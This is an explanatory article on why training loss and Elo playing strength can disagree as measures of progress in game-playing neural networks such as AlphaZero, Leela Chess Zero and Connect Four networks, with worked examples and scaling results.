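# Task performance versus training loss as measures of progress in neural networks trained on games

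## What do training loss and playing strength measure?

Training loss and playing strength are two measures of how well a neural network has learned a game such as chess, Go, Hex or Othello. Training loss is the quantity that training minimises. It measures how far the network's outputs are, on average over the training positions, from the answers that training treats as correct. Playing strength is how well the network, or an engine that uses it, scores against opponents, and researchers usually report it as an Elo rating. Training already computes the loss at every step, whereas measuring strength requires playing games. Researchers interested in one often measure the other as a proxy.

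### The network and its search

Most of the networks in this literature follow AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move. The value head predicts the result of the game as a number from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). In chess the policy head covers 4,672 moves, most of them illegal in any given position, so the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

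A stack of layers connects the board to the heads. In a residual network, each layer computes a correction and adds it to a running total, called the residual stream, and the heads read only the final state of that stream. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, is built this way, though it also rescales the total after each addition. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined a version of Leela that is a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with 15 layers and a stream that holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Because the stream has the same shape at every layer, a researcher can use a technique called the logit lens, which passes a middle state through the policy head, with some care over the rescaling, to see which move the head ranks highest at that layer. Some game networks are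 much simpler. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained small stacks of fully connected layers, between 4 and 256 neurons wide, on Connect Four and Pentago.

A network can choose a move alone, by taking the one with the highest policy probability. AlphaZero instead lets the network guide a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores future moves in a long series of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree of continuations. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

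U = k × p × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Neumann and Gros (2024) explain the two parts in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. Q is the average of the value head's estimates over the positions that the search has reached through the move. U is an exploration bonus, in which p is the policy head's probability for the move and k is a constant. A move with a high p and few visits gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as visits increase, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, the search adds the new value to the averages for the moves along the path, and the next simulation begins. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during training. After the last simulation, the program picks its move based on how many visits each available move received.

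### One turn of AlphaZero training

Training starts from random weights. The program plays games against itself, with MCTS choosing the moves for both sides. For every position, it records the share of search visits each move received, written π, and adds the result of the game, written z, once the game is over. The policy head is trained to match π and the value head to match z. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, which moves both outputs towards their targets, and the updated network plays the next games. For chess, Silver and colleagues used 44 million self-play games and 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each.

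A network can improve by learning to match the results of a search that it guided itself. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, explains that the network plays better with the search than without it, so the search's visit counts are better than the network's initial prediction. Training moves the prediction towards the counts, a better prediction improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

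The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

and its terms are as follows.

- (z − v)² is the squared value error. Here v is the value head's prediction and z the actual result.
- −Σ π log p is the cross-entropy between the search's visit shares and the policy head's probabilities, summed over the moves. It is lowest when p equals π.
- c‖θ‖² is a weight penalty: the sum of the squares of all the network's weights θ, times a small constant c. It discourages large weights, as a guard against overfitting, and does not depend on the position at all.

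In an invented position with three legal moves, the search splits its visits 70%, 20% and 10%, while the policy head gives the moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.89. If the value head predicts 0.4 and the game ends in a win, the squared error adds 0.36, for a total of 1.25 before the penalty. Even if p matched π exactly, the cross-entropy would still be 0.80, a minimum that depends on how evenly the search spread its visits. The value term also has a minimum. If self-play from a position wins half the time and loses half the time, the best possible prediction is 0, which gives an average squared error of 1.

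No term of this loss rewards winning. Game results enter it only as targets for the value head to predict. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, did test playing strength during training. A new network began generating the self-play games only if it played the best earlier network and won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero has no such test and always generates its games with the latest weights.

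A published loss curve may not include every term of the training loss. In the 2024 paper, Neumann and Gros leave the penalty out of the formula and concentrate on the value term. They computed that term on each network's own self-play games, and then on Connect Four positions labeled by a solver, a program that works out the true result under perfect play. The value term on self-play games is part of the training loss. The value term on solver-labeled positions is calculated the same way but with different target values, and a network can do well on one without doing equally well on the other.

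### Networks trained on recorded moves

Game networks can also be trained without self-play, through supervised training on positions paired with the moves that people played or the evaluations that an engine gave. Sandmann and colleagues cite Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a transformer on evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess engine, so that it could play without search. When the target is a single recorded move, the cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the network gave to that move.

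When two networks learn from the same fixed dataset of positions and labels, their losses are on the same scale. Researchers can also hold back some positions and compute a test loss on them, which shows whether a network has learned anything beyond its training examples. In self-play, the positions and targets change as the network changes, so a loss of 1.2 early in training does not measure the same thing as a loss of 1.2 late in training.

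Sequence models, a further variant, are language models that learn from games written as lists of moves, such as the chess models Karvonen studied. They are trained only to predict the next item in the list, and they are not shown the board. The target is whatever the player did next, even if it was a blunder. The loss therefore measures how well the model predicts the players in the dataset, which is a different skill from beating them.

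### Elo ratings

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised his rating system for human chess players. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player with a lead of d points the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. The stronger player should score about 64%. That could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws; the formula does not separate the two. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. (The AlphaZero paper prints its version of the formula with e in place of 10. Read literally, that would turn a 100-point lead into 56%, so the usual form is the one to use.)

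Underneath the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every player a positive number γ for strength and sets the expected score of the first player against the second at

E = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

An Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, r = 400 log₁₀ γ, as Neumann and Gros set out in the 2022 paper. A 100-point lead corresponds to 1.78 times the strength, which again gives 1.78/2.78 = 0.64. Because the scale is logarithmic, if a graph shows the rating rising in a straight line with each tenfold increase in the number of weights, γ is rising as a power of the number of weights.

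To rate a set of networks, researchers play them against one another and find the ratings that best fit all the results, often with the program BayesElo. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating changes no predictions, so researchers must choose a reference point for the scale. Jones, who worked on Hex, set perfect play to zero using MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Silver and colleagues tied their scale to published ratings of existing engines.

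The model also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should beat C by a predictable margin. Jones considers this the system's main limitation and gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which Elo ratings carry no information. Draws also complicate the ratings, because they are so common in high-level chess that a given gap in skill produces a smaller gap in points than it would in shogi or Go.

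Playing strength also depends on how much search the network uses. Jones tested the same saved network with search trees ranging from a single node to 512, and the larger trees made it substantially stronger with the same weights. An Elo figure for "the network" may therefore describe a network that plays its top policy move without search, as in Sandmann and colleagues' main tournament, or one that searches for a second before each move, as in the AlphaZero training curves. The training loss measures the two heads' outputs directly and involves no search beyond the one that produced the targets.

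### Other measures of task performance

Games are slow and their results noisy, so researchers use several shorter tests alongside them.

Puzzle solve rate is the share of chess puzzles that a network gets right. Sandmann and colleagues used 10,000 puzzles graded by difficulty, and counted a puzzle as solved when the network found the listed line of play or another move that gave immediate checkmate. Puzzles test tactics, and the winning move is often a sacrifice or another forcing move of a kind that is rare in ordinary play. Puzzles are therefore a poor sample of the positions that arise in a network's games.

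Move-match accuracy is the share of positions in which the network's top move is the one that a given human or engine chose. It is closely related to cross-entropy but coarser. In the three-move example above, if the policy head's probabilities changed from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 35% and 25%, the cross-entropy would rise from 0.89 to 0.99 but the accuracy would stay the same.

Legal-move rate is the share of a network's moves that the rules allow. It is a useful test for a sequence model, which writes moves as text and can write an illegal one. For AlphaZero it would always be 100%, because the program removes illegal moves from consideration.

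A stricter measure is available for games that have a solver. In their 2024 paper, Neumann and Gros added up the probability that the search assigned to optimal moves in Connect Four, meaning those that preserve a win, or a draw where no win is possible. This measure needs no opponent, but it can't be used for chess or Go as a whole because nobody has solved them.

### Checkpoints and layers

Progress in a game network can mean improvement over the course of training. To measure it, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen moments, and test each one. Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints across roughly 200 networks, spacing them so that each interval covered more computation than the last. Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's Elo against training steps and found that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after about 300,000 of its 700,000 steps. Their curve doesn't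 show how the loss changed over those steps.

The second kind of progress is through the layers of one trained network as it processes a single position. The weights stay fixed while the residual stream changes from the raw board to the input of the output heads, and researchers can examine it after each layer. Some use the logit lens to get a move. Others use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept such as "this king is in danger" from the activations.

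The loss is harder to obtain on this second axis, across the network's layers, because training computes it only at the output heads. Computing a loss for a middle layer requires a way to get move probabilities from that layer and a target to compare them with.

### Why researchers turn to playing strength

Calculating Leela's training loss on a position requires a search target, but measuring its playing strength against opponents does not. Anyone can download Leela's weights, but they don't come with a target for every position a researcher may want to study. Sandmann and colleagues used chess puzzles that had most likely never occurred in training, so they had to run the self-play search on each puzzle, with the original settings, to find out what the training target would have been.

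Even when the targets are available, the losses of two networks may not be comparable. Suppose a longer search on the three-move position had put all its visits on the first move. The same policy head, with the same 50%, 30% and 20%, would then have a cross-entropy of 0.69 instead of 0.89. The network would look better although it had not changed. Training on different self-play games, or on searches of different lengths, causes similar differences in loss, and there is no simple correction for them. Loss cannot be used at all to compare a network with some other kinds of program. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017 evaluated positions with hand-built features and tuned weights, so the two programs had no common loss, but they could still be compared by playing 100 games.

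Playing strength is usually what people want to know about. In 2022, Neumann and Gros used it to measure how AlphaZero networks scale, whereas comparable studies of language models use test loss. In their 2024 paper, they call loss "only a proxy for performance". Sandmann and colleagues instead use playing strength as a proxy for loss reduction when they compare Leela's layers. Measuring strength can also take considerable compute. Rating Jones's 2,800 checkpoints took about 700 million matches and about 100 hours of GPU time, compared with about 500 hours to train the networks.

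## Why can a network with lower loss play worse?

A researcher who ranks networks by playing strength and treats the result as a ranking by loss assumes that the two orders agree. The formula for the loss does not guarantee this. Agreement depends on several assumptions:

- The positions that contribute most to the average loss are also the ones that decide games.
- A better probability for the right move changes which move the network plays.
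- Errors on the training positions predict errors, and their cost, in the network's own games.
- All the networks in the comparison have the same training targets.
- Search, where the networks use it, corrects their errors to the same degree.
- The opponents and other rating conditions do not favor one network.
- The score rises steadily as individual moves improve.

A network with much lower loss can still play better when one of these conditions is slightly violated, but when two networks have similar losses, one violation is enough to make the network with lower loss play worse.

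### Averages and decisive positions

Training loss is an average over positions, so each kind of position affects it in proportion to how often it occurs. In an invented set of 100 positions, 95 are quiet, with several moves about equally good, and 5 are critical, with only one winning move. Two networks, P and Q, have the following losses, in nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

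| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a quiet position | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Probability of the winning move in a critical position | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a losing move in a critical position | 0.5 | at most 0.1 |
| Loss on a critical position | 0.916 | 0.105 |
| Mean loss over all 100 positions | 0.996 | 1.003 |
| Critical positions solved by the top move | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

P has the lower mean loss because its small advantage on the quiet positions totals 4.75 nats, more than the 4.05 nats from Q's large advantage on the critical ones. But P plays the losing move in every critical position. If 5% of positions are critical and the network makes 40 moves per game, it will face at least one in 87% of games (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

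In self-play data, some positions occur far more often than others. Neumann and Gros found that positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow Zipf's law, in which the nth most common position has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. If α were exactly 1 and a million different positions occurred, the 100 most common would make up 36% of the positions averaged in the loss. In Connect Four, the most common positions are mostly openings, which are also the hardest to solve by search, so frequency and importance partly coincide. They coincide less in Oware and Checkers, where positions near the end of the game are also common and the largest networks lost strength.

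In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of weighting training positions. They collected positions from games on Lichess, an online chess site, labeled them with Stockfish 16 and removed duplicates. They trained one network on positions drawn evenly from this set and another on positions drawn as often as they occur in real games, which gives common openings more weight. The first network matched Stockfish's best move in 63.0% of test positions and solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 48.2% and 49.9% for the second. The test set also had no duplicates, which favored the first network, and the comparison includes neither loss nor Elo. But it shows that the weighting of training positions can greatly change what a network learns.

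### Probabilities and rankings

If a network always plays its most probable move, changes in its probabilities affect its play only when they change which move ranks first. Suppose a little more training raises P's probability for the winning move in the critical positions from 0.4 to 0.46 and lowers its probability for the losing move from 0.5 to 0.45. P's mean loss falls by 0.007 nats, and it now solves all five positions instead of none. Suppose Q's probability for the winning move in those positions drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Q's mean loss rises by 0.020 nats, almost three times the change in P's, but its moves stay the same.

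A very low loss does guarantee that the network's top move is usually right. If the target is a single move and the cross-entropy is below ln 2, or 0.69, the network gives that move a probability above one half, so it must be the top move. The share of positions with a wrong top move is therefore at most the mean loss divided by 0.69. A mean loss of 0.07 would limit errors to about 10%. At P's loss of 0.996, the limit is 144%, so it doesn't constrain the error rate.

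Accurate value predictions can also fail to rank the moves. Most of the networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained predict the win percentage after each legal move and play the move with the highest prediction. Their labels assign 100% to every forced checkmate, whether it takes three moves or five. A network that predicts 100% for both has close to the lowest possible loss, but its predictions don't distinguish the faster win from the slower one. In overwhelming positions, the networks sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was drawn or even lost. For games on Lichess, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this.

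How a network ranks the moves below its top choice also matters. In the same study, one network learned to predict win percentages for positions and another learned to predict Stockfish's best move. They matched that best move about equally often, in 58.5% and 56.7% of test positions. Kendall's tau, which compares each network's ranking of all the legal moves with Stockfish's, was 0.215 for the first and 0.116 for the second. In a tournament between networks trained in these two ways on the same number of games, the first kind rated 257 Elo points higher. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that labels naming only the best move discard too much information, because Stockfish had also evaluated the alternatives. Comparing the two networks' losses could not have shown which was better, since one loss measures errors in predicting win percentages and the other measures errors in predicting moves.

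### Positions that follow from the network's own mistakes

A network trained on recorded games learns from positions that other players reached. In its own games it also meets positions that follow from its own mistakes, and the training data may contain nothing like them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem for programs that learn to copy an expert, and proved that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

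J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

T is the number of moves, and ε is how often the network departs from the expert's choice on positions from the expert's own games. J is the total expected cost, with each move costing between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one departure over T moves is at most Tε. After a departure, the network may be in unfamiliar positions for the rest of the game, where it can make mistakes on up to T moves.

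With 40 moves and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 16 extra bad moves, compared with 0.4 if one error never led to another. The bound is a worst case, but errors do compound in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem from Kääriäinen in which the same length and error rate give an expected 6.4 mistakes.

The limit grows with the square of the number of moves because it counts a loss at every move, whereas a game of chess has one result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) cap the total payoff at R. The limit then becomes RTε, where T is the number of moves and ε is the error rate, so it grows only in proportion to the number of moves. In a game worth one point, a player with an error rate of 1% can lose up to 0.4 points over 40 moves.

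They also prove a stronger result for networks trained with cross-entropy. The cross-entropies of the expert's moves in a game add up to −log of the probability that the network would have chosen all of them, so a low total limits the chance that the network departs from the expert anywhere in the game. In the simplest case, the number of expert games needed to reach a given standard does not depend on how long the games are. This case requires an expert that always makes the same choice in the same position, one network that makes all the moves, and a setting of its weights that reproduces the expert exactly. Consistent with this result, longer episodes did not widen the gap to the expert in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. A chess network of modest size probably cannot reproduce Stockfish exactly, as the simplest case requires. The theorem also concerns how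 many games are enough, so it does not imply that the one with lower loss of two imperfect networks plays better.

Departures from the expert also differ in cost. The exact relation between errors and results is the performance difference lemma, which Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves and credits to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, and compare the network with a reference player. Then

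V(network) − V(reference) = Σ E[A(s, a)]

The sum runs over the moves of a game, and V is the expected result. The positions s and moves a come from games that the network plays. A(s, a), called the advantage, is the expected result if the network plays a in position s and the reference player then takes over, minus the expected result if the reference player takes over at s. If the reference player plays as well as possible against this opponent, A is zero for a move that keeps the expected result the same and negative for a move that lowers it.

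Suppose one network departs from the reference ten times a game and loses 0.001 points each time, while another departs once a game and loses 0.5 points. The first makes ten times as many errors but loses only 0.01 points a game. To predict results, an error measure would have to use positions from the network's own games and weight each error by the points it loses, and cross-entropy on a fixed dataset does neither.

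Game results are an average too, and they leave out positions a player avoids. Kakade and Langford point out that average reward barely responds to improvement in rarely visited states, even when the best policy must pass through them. In their two-state example, ordinary gradient training cut the share of time spent in one state from 20% to as little as one part in ten million, and progress almost stopped. An Elo rating likewise contains little information about openings a network never plays.

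Chess provides some evidence of these effects. Strong players who reviewed the games of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network found that when it lost to other engines, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. A smaller network from the same study had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces, making positions unfamiliar from the first move. Lichess rates the two variants separately, so the ratings are only roughly comparable.

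Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner plays, the expert gives the right move for every position the learner reached, and these moves are added to the training data. If ε is then measured on the learner's own positions, the learner does worse than the expert by at most uTε, where u is the most that one departure from the expert's play can worsen the result when the expert takes over afterwards. AlphaZero's self-play works similarly, with search as the expert. Self-play still leaves out positions that arise only against a very different opponent.

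### Targets that change during training

In self-play the targets change along with the network. The policy term of the loss splits into two parts:

−Σ π log p = H(π) + KL(π‖p)

The first part, H(π) = −Σ π log π, is the entropy of the search's visit shares, which is high when the search spreads its visits evenly. The second, KL(π‖p) = Σ π log(π/p), is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy head's output is from the visit shares and is zero when the two match. In the earlier three-move position, the cross-entropy of 0.89 is the sum of 0.80 entropy and 0.09 divergence. A gradient step treats the targets as fixed, so it can reduce only the divergence. Both parts change between two checkpoints, as in this invented example.

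| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Search's visit shares | 40%, 30%, 30% | 90%, 8%, 2% |
| Policy head's probabilities | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Entropy of the target | 1.089 | 0.375 |
| KL divergence | 0.010 | 0.227 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.099 | 0.602 |

The loss falls by almost half while the policy head moves further from its target. The early network matches its target almost perfectly because a search guided by an untrained network barely favors any move over the others. The loss can also rise while the network improves. If a stronger search finds three moves equally good where a weaker one favored a single move, the target's entropy goes up, which can raise the loss.

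The value term has the same problem. Its minimum is 1 for a position from which the player to move wins half of the self-play games and loses the other half. If that player wins 90% of the games between later networks, the best prediction is 0.8 and the minimum falls to 0.36. The value loss would fall by nearly two thirds even if the value head were perfectly accurate at both checkpoints. Neumann and Gros note that such shifts mainly affect early positions, because the result of a nearly finished game depends little on the players' skill.

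Subtracting the target's entropy from each policy loss leaves the divergence from that target, but the two divergences are still measured against different targets. A network can very closely match the output of a weak search and still play badly.

### What search does to errors

Loss and playing strength also depend on the policy and value heads in different proportions. A network that plays its top policy move does not use the value head, so a better value prediction lowers the loss but does not by itself change any move. The value head matters more with MCTS, because the exploration bonus U fades during the search. Neumann and Gros argue that AlphaZero would play almost randomly with a random value head, but would be only somewhat weaker with a policy head that gave all moves equal probability.

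Search can correct P's mistake in the critical positions. Suppose the value head's estimates average +0.8 after the winning move and −0.8 after the losing one, and the constant k in U is 1.5. After 100 visits, 80 to the winning move and 20 to the losing one, Q + U is 0.8 + 0.07 = 0.87 for the winning move and −0.8 + 0.36 = −0.44 for the losing one. The search keeps preferring the winning move, so P plays it, even though its weights and loss haven't changed.

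Search can also miss a move because its policy probability is too low. Suppose the winning move has a probability of 0.001, the alternatives have a Q of 0.1, and the program gives unvisited moves a Q of 0. After 800 simulations, the bonus for the winning move is 1.5 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.04, which is still below 0.1, so the search has never tried the move. With a probability of 0.05, the search would have tried it within a few dozen simulations. Without search, this difference in probability has no effect, since the winning move would not be the policy's top move in either case.

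Ruoss and colleagues rated each of two well-known networks in three ways. In the "value head alone" version, the program evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the move with the best evaluation.

| Network | Policy head alone | Value head alone | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Each row describes one set of weights. Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy head and 566 to Leela's, which reduced the gap between the networks from 515 points to 388. Ruoss and colleagues did not compare the networks' training losses, but no single loss could match all three columns.

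### Opponents and temperature

The same network can have very different ratings against different opponents. The largest transformer in Ruoss and colleagues' study reached 2895 on Lichess in 174 games against people, but 2299 in 228 games that were almost all against bots. They offer three explanations. People often resign in lost positions, so the network, which is unreliable at finishing won games, doesn't have to finish them. People and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. And bots may punish tactical mistakes more consistently. The researchers do not determine how much each explanation contributes to the gap of almost 600 points.

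Ratings also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of move is. AlphaZero can choose each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the move's number of search visits and T is the temperature. If three moves have 70, 20 and 10 visits, the most-visited move has a probability of 70% at T = 1 and 91% at T = 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

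When Neumann and Gros rated Connect Four networks at different temperatures, the rate at which strength rose with network size varied with temperature. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the chance of playing an optimal move in a given position hardly changed, so they attribute the different rates to the positions that came up. At very low temperatures the networks repeated the same games, and a small set of positions made up 75% to 90% of all those they visited. A rating from such games rests on much less evidence than a rating from the same number of different games. Ruoss and colleagues avoided some of this repetition by starting their tournament games from a catalog of standard openings.

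### Thresholds and apparent jumps

Many chess puzzles require several correct moves in a row. If a network finds each move independently with probability p, it solves a puzzle of k moves with probability p^k. Increasing p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the solve rate on four-move puzzles from 24% to 66%, while the average loss per move falls from 0.36 to 0.11 nats. The solve rate can therefore stay low for a long time and then climb quickly while the loss declines steadily.

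Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every move in the sequence is correct. In one comparison, a simple convolutional network matched Stockfish's best move in 37.6% of test positions and solved 17.3% of puzzles, while a transformer reached 63.0% and 83.3%. The transformer's match rate was less than twice as high, but its solve rate was almost five times as high. The formula cannot reproduce these figures exactly, because the puzzles use different positions from the test set and the moves within a puzzle are not independent, since a network that finds the first move of a combination will often find the rest.

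Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), responding to reports that language models gain some abilities suddenly once they reach a certain size. They argued that the probability p of getting each token (a word or part of a word) right may rise smoothly, while a score that requires all k tokens to be right behaves like p^k. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became gradual improvements. With larger test sets, they found that small models that had seemed to fail completely were right some of the time. The researchers also made image networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

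One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. Jason Wei, who had co-written an influential paper on emergent abilities, pointed out that an arithmetic answer is wrong if one digit is wrong. Similarly, a chess player who sacrifices a queen but misses the last move of the combination does not get the result the sacrifice was meant to achieve. A sudden rise in solved puzzles is a real change in what the network can do, even if its loss did not change suddenly.

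A second reply is that smoother scores may not always remove the jump. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), plotted task performance against training loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scores. Their result is a reason not to infer smooth progress on a task from a smooth loss curve. Nor can a jump in the loss be inferred from a jump in task performance, because, as Schaeffer and his co-authors argued, the jump can come from the choice of score. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that strong chess emerges only with enough data and a large enough network, but their main scaling plot shows whole-sequence puzzle accuracy, which would make even gradual improvement look abrupt.

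### Which assumptions can be checked?

A fixed test set labeled by a solver or a strong engine removes the problem of moving targets, because every checkpoint is tested on the same positions against the same answers. A lower loss then means a closer match to those answers. Neumann and Gros did this for Connect Four with exact labels. They computed the loss both on positions from each network's own games and on a pool of positions from several networks, to check whether the choice of positions affected the trend. Ruoss and colleagues took 1,000 games from a different month than their training games, which gave about 62,000 positions and 1.8 million move evaluations. About 15% of the positions also occur in the training data, mostly from openings, so researchers interested in new positions should report results on those separately.

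A researcher who has evaluations of every legal move can also check the effect of averaging by calculating the loss only on positions where the best move is much better than the second best. The researcher can also calculate how much win percentage the network's chosen moves give up on average, which is close to the quantity in the performance difference lemma. Kendall's tau and move-match accuracy, reported next to the loss, show whether a change in probabilities has changed the ranking.

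Researchers can test the effect of a network's own mistakes by letting it play, labeling the positions it reaches, and comparing its error there with its error on the fixed set. DAgger collects data the same way but also retrains the network. Playing the same checkpoints with no search, a short search and a long search shows whether their ranking depends on the search. Repeating the ratings with a second group of opponents and another temperature shows whether the ranking depends on those conditions. For puzzles, scoring each move as well as the whole sequence shows whether a jump comes from requiring the whole sequence to be correct.

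Other assumptions are harder to check. The training targets of a published self-play network are usually unavailable. Chess is also unsolved, so labels produced by an engine contain that engine's errors. Ruoss and colleagues labeled their data with a version of Stockfish that had 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and this version rated 2711 in their tournament. The same engine rated 2935 when it could divide about the same total time among the moves as it chose. Where a network and the weaker version disagree, the network may sometimes be right, but its move will still count as an error in the test loss.

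## How closely have loss and playing strength moved together as networks grew?

Few studies report both loss and playing strength for the same game networks. Most researchers who trained networks of many sizes reported their ratings but not their losses. The ratings rise steadily with network size and training compute, much as the loss of language models falls, so the game networks' losses plausibly fell too. The clearest comparison of the two measures dates from 2026 and covers four small chess networks.

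### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones measured playing strength in Elo but did not report loss values.

For each board size, Jones took the highest Elo that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. The resulting curve is flat at first, at the level of random play. It then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play, which has an Elo of zero on this scale. A single equation fits the climb on all seven boards:

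Elo = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

Ten times as much training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, adds about 500 points. Moving from an 8×8 board to a 9×9 board lowers playing strength by 430 points, and recovering them takes about 7 times as much compute (10^(430/510)). By this formula, perfect play on the 9×9 board needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Jones summarizes the slope as a player with twice its opponent's compute winning about two thirds of the time. Under the fitted slope, doubling compute adds 154 points, which gives a win rate of 71%. The two-thirds figure matches a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Jones speculates that a Hex network similarly has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but treats the match as a coincidence unless it also appears in other games.

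Jones also looked for sudden jumps in Elo, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key idea, and found none. The smooth Elo curve is consistent with a smoothly falling loss but doesn't prove that the loss fell smoothly. Loss may well keep falling after Elo levels off at perfect play, because the policy head can still move closer to its targets.

All these ratings used a search of 64 nodes, the same size as in training. When Jones varied the search size on the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a search about 15 times smaller at the same Elo, down to a single node. A lightly trained network with a large search can therefore have the same rating as a heavily trained one with almost no search, though their losses presumably differ.

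### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros found the same kind of straight line in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five tokens and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They trained every network size six times, for 10,000 steps each, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, each consisting of a network and its search. In both games, strength γ rose as a power of the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and as a power of training compute, with a smaller exponent for compute. They later added Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds.

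| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against parameters | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best network size against compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

An exponent of 0.88 means a gain of 352 Elo points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so a network twice the size of its opponent should score 65%. An exponent of 0.55 means a gain of 220 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Jones's slope corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3, more than twice the 0.55 for compute. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but suggest the reason may be that the games differ or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. The Oware figures are less certain, because those networks needed longer training and the largest ones played worse than medium-sized ones.

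Ratings from games between closely related agents could be misleading if they all share the same weaknesses, so Neumann and Gros had the Connect Four agents play a perfect solver. The largest agents came within 10 Elo points of it, which confirmed that their ratings had leveled off because they were close to perfect play. The solver was less useful for rating weak agents. The weakest was almost 1,200 points behind and would be expected to win about one game in 1,000, and several agents never won, which left them with a rating of minus infinity.

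To rate the weak agents, Neumann and Gros made weaker versions of the solver. The solver gives each move a score q, which is higher the sooner the move forces a win and lower the sooner it allows a loss. Each weakened version picks a move with probability proportional to e^(q/T), so its play ranges from nearly perfect at a low temperature T to nearly random at a high one. They then recalculated the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero agents. The exponent for network size was almost identical, so the power law is not a product of the original pool of opponents. In Pentago they lacked a perfect opponent, so they used their best agent with ten times the usual search and, for the first half of the game, used a database of solved positions to restrict it to optimal moves.

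In the same paper, Neumann and Gros tested loss and concluded that neither the policy loss nor the value loss is a good indicator of how performance scales. They generated Connect Four positions by playing random moves, labeled them with the solver, and computed the fully trained networks' losses on them. The policy loss fell as networks grew, but only within a narrow range, and it stayed far above its minimum of 0.336. The smallest networks had a higher policy loss than a uniform guess over the legal moves. The value loss first fell and then rose, so the largest networks had a value loss close to that of the smallest.

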